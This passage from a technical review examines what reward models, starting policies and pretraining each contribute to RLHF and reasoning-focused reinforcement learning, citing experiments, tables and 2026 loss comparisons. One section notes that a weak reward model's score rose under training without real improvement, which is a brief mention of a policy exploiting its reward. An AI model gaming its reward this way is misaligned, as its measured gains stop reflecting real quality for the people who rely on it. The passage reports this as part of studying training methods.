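| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold evaluator | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different SFT data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Each correlation covers only six reward models, including the artificial one, so a single result can change it a lot. Reward variance alone was a strong predictor only in the first set-up. In the last set-up no measure predicted much, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the reward models being too similar. The combined measure was a better predictor than variance alone in every set-up, which makes sense if variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction.

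### Different reward models for different policies

If only the policy in the example changes, so that it writes C 39.99% of the time and B 0.01%, Judge 1's scores and accuracy stay the same, but its reward variance rises from 0.00005 to 0.06, more than a thousandfold. Judge 1, which trained the old policy very slowly, would therefore train the new one at a reasonable speed.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They imagined two excellent answers and two reward models. The first reward model gives a high score to the first answer and the same low score to everything else. The second does the same for the second answer. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer and almost never the first.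 This can happen even when the two policies start out equally good on average.

They then trained six real starting policies against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true quality, again measured by ArmoRM, with each reward model's RewardBench score under its name. The researchers scaled the gains separately for each policy, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

| Starting policy | GRM Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tülu 2 8B (74.5) | RM Gemma 2B (65.4) |
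|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's chatbot | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's chatbot | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was the best one for training four of the six policies. The Tülu reward model was clearly the best for one of the other two, although its RewardBench score was 16 points lower. The weakest reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was never the best, because it was inaccurate and much of the rise in its score did not reflect real improvement.

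The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, though the choice sometimes makes little difference. In the last row, all four gains are within the margin of error. The rankings also changed with the training algorithm. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, another common method, the Tülu reward model lost its lead with the 1-billion-parameter Llama SFT policy, and all four reward models performed about equally. Some of what looks like a good fit between a reward model and a policy may be a good fit between the reward model and the algorithm.

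The reward variances may also help explain why stronger policies gain less from RLHF. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they were between 0.50 and 0.64 for the SFT policy and between 0.26 and 0.34 for Meta's finished chatbot, so on this scale the finished chatbot's answers to the same prompt received more similar scores. Those answers may have been more alike in quality, or the reward models may have missed differences between them.

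### Seventeen training runs from one policy

RewardBench measures reward models without reference to any policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether scores on its successor, *RewardBench 2*, predict anything useful. In most of the newer test, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

For best-of-n, the scores predicted results very well. The researchers had the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the best. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak policy because finished chatbots got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

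They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Each run took two days on 16 processors, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The best-of-n column uses a different set of tests, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-n result | Result after PPO |
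|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu 3, trained on other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three poor ones, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 20.8, 39.7 and 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |

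The nine reward models in the first row had benchmark scores spanning 19 points, but the chatbots trained with them performed almost equally well. The best chatbot scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. All nine chatbots scored close to 60.3, the result for a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO on much the same preferences. Once a reward model of this kind was reasonably good, making it more accurate did not improve the chatbot.

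The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate of the 17 and the best at picking answers, but they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues concluded that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. These reward models and the policy both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so the mismatch must come from later training. Reducing the KL penalty did not remove it.

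It is not clear why this mismatch does so much damage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, much as they inherit its values. A Llama-based reward model might therefore train a Tülu policy to write like Llama rather than to give better answers. The Llama-based reward models chose well among the starting policy's answers, so the problem may begin only once training has changed what the policy writes. Low reward variance could also be a cause, but the researchers did not report reward variance for these runs.

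The Chatbot Arena test is evidence against a general rule that the reward model and the policy should share an origin. The InternLM2 7B reward model, from an unrelated family, raised a Llama policy's score by 26 points, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve it. But the policy was trained with DPO on answers it had generated before training, which resembles best-of-n more than PPO. A shared origin may matter mostly when the policy keeps changing and the reward model has to score new kinds of answers.

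The second row of the table points to another kind of mismatch, between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this, finding that accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted which reward model would train the best policy much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the results. The drop in a reward model's accuracy on altered inputs is not a reliable guide either, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) found no significant correlation between that drop and the trained policy's win rate.

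### Ten policies and ten reward models

In *It Takes Two* (2024), Lu, Shen and colleagues varied both the starting model and the reward model, which is necessary to compare their contributions. They made ten starting policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B by changing the amount of training data, then ran RLHF with every combination on questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured how accurately the reward models predicted human preferences.

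Better policies and better reward models both led to better chatbots, but beyond a certain quality, improving either one no longer helped. The best policy and the best reward model both seemed sound on the usual tests. The policy wrote good answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and the reward model could tell good reference answers to those prompts from bad ones.

The reward model did worse on answers the policies had written. Lu and colleagues had people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from two of the policies, and the best reward model's rankings differed from the human ones on 35% to 40% of the pairs. Much of this mismatch could be ordinary human disagreement, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other about 27% of the time.

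A further experiment gives better evidence that the mismatch did harm. The researchers removed the prompts on which the reward model and the human judges disagreed, then trained again with the same two models. The chatbot improved, even with less data, because training on the removed prompts had been teaching the policy the wrong things.

Since human checks are expensive, they also devised an automatic score for each prompt I:

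$$\text{SEAM}(I)=\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid I)\,\varepsilon(y)$$

The sum covers a sample of answers that the reward model may misjudge, and ε(y) is the size of its error on the answer y. One way to find such answers is to ask GPT-4 for deliberately worse versions of a good answer and check whether the reward model prefers them. An error adds a lot to the sum only if the policy is likely to write that answer, since a mistake about an answer the policy never writes does no harm. Filtering the training prompts with this measure improved RLHF results by 4.5%.

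The ten policies and ten reward models all started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model and differed only in how much data they were trained on. The plateau therefore shows what happens when both get more of the same data. A larger base model or a different kind of reward model might have raised it. In a separate test, however, Lu and colleagues found that scaling up the model did not remove the mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

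### What is left of the first two positions

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues' most accurate reward models were among the least useful for PPO, and Razin and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model may not train a better chatbot than a less accurate one. A reward model's benchmark score therefore cannot be used to measure how much it contributes to a chatbot's ability.

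But the same experiments show that the choice of reward model can matter a great deal. Malik and colleagues' policy had the same starting point each time, but its final score ranged from 38.0 to 60.7 depending on the reward model. The worst of these reward models was deliberately made to fail, but the nine in the Arena test were all serious products. The best and worst chatbots trained with those nine were 44 points apart, almost the same gap as between Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter chatbots.

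Tülu 3 reached about 60 with each of nine well-matched reward models, which gives the starting-model view some support. The choice among competent reward models that suit the policy may hardly matter, in which case something else limits the result, perhaps the starting policy. Reward variance also depends partly on the policy, because no reward model can give different scores to identical answers. But a small gain from RLHF is weak evidence that a strong policy had little left to learn, because the reward model may have given the policy's better and worse answers nearly the same score.

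The third position explains these results best but is still not much use for prediction. "Fit" has meant the spread of scores in one study, shared ancestry in another and similar prompts in a third, and no single measure has worked in every set-up. Developers can at least test a candidate reward model on their own policy's answers to the prompts they plan to use. They may have to repeat the test whenever they change the starting policy, because the same reward model may not suit the new one.

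## Whether reinforcement learning can add skills the starting model lacks

When RLHF improves a chatbot only slightly, either the starting model or the reward model may be the limit. Verifiable rewards largely rule out the reward model, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution makes few mistakes. If two training runs with such a reward end differently, the reason is usually the starting model, the choice of problems, or the amount and method of training. Researchers have therefore used mathematics and programming to test whether the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve or only gives it a head start.

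This kind of training is not RLHF, because it uses no model of human preferences, and its results are little guide to tone or helpfulness. But some of its findings also apply to RLHF, because in both cases the policy learns only from its own answers, and the reweighting formula holds for any reward. If a policy can't learn to solve a problem with a nearly perfect check, it probably won't learn to with a learned reward model that makes more mistakes. The exception is when a reward model gives partial credit. If all the policy's answers fail, a check that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives it nothing to learn from, but a reward model can score one failed answer above another.

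### Solving a problem at least once

The main measure in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

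$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can greatly raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has 100 problems of three kinds, and training changes the model's chance of solving each kind as follows.

| Problems | Chance per attempt, before | Chance per attempt, after | Solved within 256 attempts, before | Solved within 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
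| 40 moderate | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 hard | 5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 very hard | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| All 100 | 22% | 62% | 98% | 85% |

The trained model is almost three times as likely as the starting model to solve a problem on a single attempt, and anyone using it as a chatbot would prefer it. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model solves more of them. Training favoured the approaches that worked on most problems, so the trained model has nearly lost some unusual approaches that the very hard problems needed.

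Lucky guesses also raise pass@k when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 256 independent guesses would find the answer to about 23% of the problems. A high pass@256 is therefore good evidence of ability only if someone has checked the reasoning or if guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as it is with most programming tasks.

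### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained with verifiable rewards. They tested several model families and training algorithms on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 kept rising as pass@256 fell.

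They also calculated how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and found that the base models could already have written them. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from, and cannot exceed, those of the base models. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could give a model ways of reasoning that its base lacked. DeepSeek's small student models, which learned from R1's output, are an example.

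Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had merely guessed well by reading the models' solutions to the GSM8K problems they solved least often. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution reached the right answer by sound reasoning. On harder tests, right answers are more likely to be lucky. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. The result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning, but it suggests that base models catch up at large k partly by reaching right answers through wrong methods.

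The experiments of Yue and colleagues cover a set of training runs from early 2025 and do not establish what reinforcement learning can do. The six algorithms they compared gave similar results, and all left pass@1 far below the base model's pass@256. The trained models were nowhere near reliably solving every problem that the base model could occasionally solve, so the experiments did not test what training would do beyond that point.

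### Why the policy has to find an answer first

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) explained theoretically why the starting policy matters so much in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They assumed that a training algorithm can learn about the starting policy only by sampling answers from it. Their measure of how well the starting policy covers the good answers compares it with the best policy, π*:

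$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the best policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting policy gives it with probability p, then C is 1/p. C is also the average number of samples needed from the starting policy to see the answer once. For example, if the starting policy gives the answer one time in a million, C is a million.

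They proved that the computation any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as C. The number of rewards it needs can grow more slowly, because a clever algorithm can choose which answers to score. A better algorithm can need fewer human labels or expensive tests, but in the worst case it still has to search for a long time to find an answer that the starting policy hardly ever writes.

The search can be much shorter if the algorithm explores an answer piece by piece. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the starting policy gets each one right half the time. It will write a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a checker could confirm each step before the policy started the next, the policy would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Foster and colleagues proved that, under extra assumptions about what the policy can represent, the computation required for this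 kind of exploration depends on how well the starting policy covers individual tokens rather than complete answers.

These theorems cover a simplified class of policies and the hardest problems for that class. In a real network, training on one problem also changes the policy's answers to others, so a rare answer may become more common. Suppose a problem needs six skills, and the policy applies each correctly 10% of the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would make no progress. But if the policy first trains on easier problems that each need one of the six skills, and its success rate on every skill rises to 90%, it will solve the hard problem 53% of the time before any training on it.

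Whether the starting model limits what the trained model can do therefore depends largely on whether training can progress from easier problems to harder ones. The starting model still needs some ability for training to build on, which in this example was six unreliable skills.

### Longer training and new combinations of skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, a subject developers had already trained their models on heavily. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. Like repeated rounds of RLHF, this allowed the policy to move much further from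 its start than a fixed reference model would.

Single-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model also solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. When many attempts were allowed, the improvement was greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On many mathematics tests, where the starting model had been strong, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

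*ProRL* started with one of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, rather than with a base model. Its starting policy therefore already had ways of reasoning that a much larger model had developed through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that training could take the model beyond the abilities of its starting policy, but not that 2,000 steps would have done the same for the Qwen base model.

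Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so a skill that looks new may only have been rare in that data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names. They taught a Llama model what each function does, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two functions in succession. The model learned to do this and also became better at applying three or more, which it had never been trained to do.

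Part of what the model learned was a general skill of combining operations. The improvement carried over to a different kind of task, in which the model knew the separate operations but had not practiced combining them. Supervised training on the same data produced none of these effects. So reinforcement learning did add a skill here, but one built from operations the model already knew.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue pretrained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it required. Pretraining covered problems with up to ten operations, and the researchers then varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning.

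- On problems that pretraining had already covered well, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@128.
- On problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, it raised pass@128 as well, so the models could solve problems that had been out of reach.
- On problems far beyond what the models could do, it achieved little, because they almost never found a solution to reinforce.

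They also tested whether the models could apply a familiar kind of reasoning in an unfamiliar setting, with different objects and a different story. Reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to a setting that was absent from pretraining, but including the setting in around 1% of the pretraining data was enough for it to succeed.

These results explain much of the disagreement. A test of problems that the base model can sometimes solve will show reinforcement learning making existing abilities reliable, while a test of problems just beyond its reach may show new ones. The results also suggest that developers should make the training problems harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. However, this much control required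 artificial tasks and small models, and real problems are not labelled with the number of operations they need.

### When random rewards work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that crediting the reward for a model's improvement under reinforcement learning can be badly wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether an answer was correct, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

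| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with most of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. The other model families tested, including Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards and needed informative ones to improve.

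Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen model often working through problems by writing code, which it could not run. The model was more accurate when it wrote code, and training raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%, even with spurious rewards. Random rewards strengthened whatever the model already did most, which in this case was useful. This happened because the training algorithm limits how far each update can change a token's probability, and the limit slightly favours tokens that are already likely. Without the limit, random rewards should cancel out on average, and when the researchers removed it, random rewards no longer helped.

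In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen had seen the test. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen never did so on a set of problems published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, but random or wrong rewards did not.

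The two explanations are compatible. Random rewards could strengthen recall of a memorised solution just as they strengthen the use of code. On either account, reinforcement learning brought out something Qwen already had, and the reward hardly contributed. But the result is specific to one model family and older tests. The new arithmetic problems show that a correct reward matters when the model has no memorised solution to recall.

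Memorised answers weaken some of the evidence on both sides. Many studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning used Qwen models and well-known mathematics problems, so almost any reward might have produced some of the gains they reported. Memorised answers can also inflate a base model's score at large k, making the model seem able to reason its way to more solutions than it can. They are a less likely explanation for the 13-point rise that Fan and colleagues obtained with an untrained judge, because the policy in that experiment was a Llama model.

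### The claim that pretraining is the ceiling

Some researchers still hold that pretraining sets a firm limit. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, argues that all later training, including reinforcement learning, is "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". The evidence is s1-32B, a chatbot that Yang and others made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B Instruct for 26 minutes on 1,000 difficult questions, paired with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models.

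| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 32B fine-tuned on R1's output | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Yang reasons that 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model to reason, so the model must already have had the ability, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. About half of the answers in the training set were wrong, which supports this view because the model can hardly have learned correct mathematics from wrong answers. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

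The argument is fairly convincing for the rise from 26.7% to 50% on AIME, which is seven more problems out of 30. But the model fine-tuned on R1's output, which had 800 times as many examples, solved about seven more than that, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. On the science questions, s1-32B remained almost 14 points behind o1-preview. Evidence that the starting model already had one ability does not show that it had every ability that appeared after later training.

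The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The starting model was Qwen's finished chatbot, whose abilities came from SFT and preference training as well as pretraining. The examples came from a Gemini reasoning model, so they also reflect whatever that model gained from its own later training.

In another chapter of the same dissertation, Yang took 265 articles and short books about which Llama 3 8B had little knowledge, used GPT-4 to generate 455 million tokens of text about the people, places and ideas in them, and trained the model on the result. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles and books, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. So training after the original pretraining can add knowledge. This result is consistent with the claimed ceiling only because Yang calls the added training "continued pretraining". If any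 later training that adds something counts as pretraining, no experiment could refute the claim.

"Already present" also needs a limit, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. If a base model assigned 90% probability to each token of a 1,000-token proof, its chance of writing that exact proof would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶, far too low for anyone to sample it in practice. The claim that a skill was already present becomes testable once it specifies a number of attempts. With such a number, the experiments with invented functions and controlled pretraining are counterexamples. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that reinforcement learning needs usable parts from earlier training.

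### Pretraining loss and ability in frontier models

Until November 2026, outsiders could not compare the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning in the leading commercial models, because developers did not reveal how good their base models were. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Each figure is the average next-token loss, which pretraining minimises, so a lower figure means better prediction.

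Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described OpenAI's first successful reasoning experiments, in 2023, as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI had used the same word for InstructGPT.

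Yet the loss figures fit badly with the idea that pretraining determines how capable the finished model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

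| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better base model than any of them, with a loss about 0.027 lower, which means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of 41.6% instead of 40.5%. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 lower than o3. In this comparison, the later training that turned a GPT-4o-level base into o3 added about twice as many points as the better base model did.

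Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum ability but does not limit how much later training can add.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. Equal loss on one sample of code doesn't guarantee that two base models are equally good at everything else. Reasoning models like o1 and o3 also write much more before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from the extra computation, although reinforcement learning taught them to use it well. Benchmark scores also don't show how often the base model would have succeeded in hundreds of attempts. The comparisons refute the claim that pretraining fixes how capable a model is in normal use, but they are consistent with the view that every skill was already latent in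 the base model.

They are also no particular reason to credit reward models trained on human preferences. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful and harmless. Automatic checks can supply much of the reward for science problems and code. GPT-4o had already been trained on human preferences, so o1 and o3 differed from it mainly in their added training in reasoning.

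Over a longer period, OpenAI's record suggests the balance has shifted back and forth. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures of progress, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

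Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss could stay level while the model improves. The published figures may not correct for this. The sample of code was also small. The token change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, because all three came after it.

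Since early 2026, base models have been improving quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in about two months as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The gains from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 therefore came with a much better base model and cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

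Developers may have to find out how far later training can go without further improvements of this kind. Pachocki proposed that they agree not to push pretraining loss below certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Yang's argument implies that such training would exhaust the abilities already in the base model. A limit on pretraining would test both predictions.
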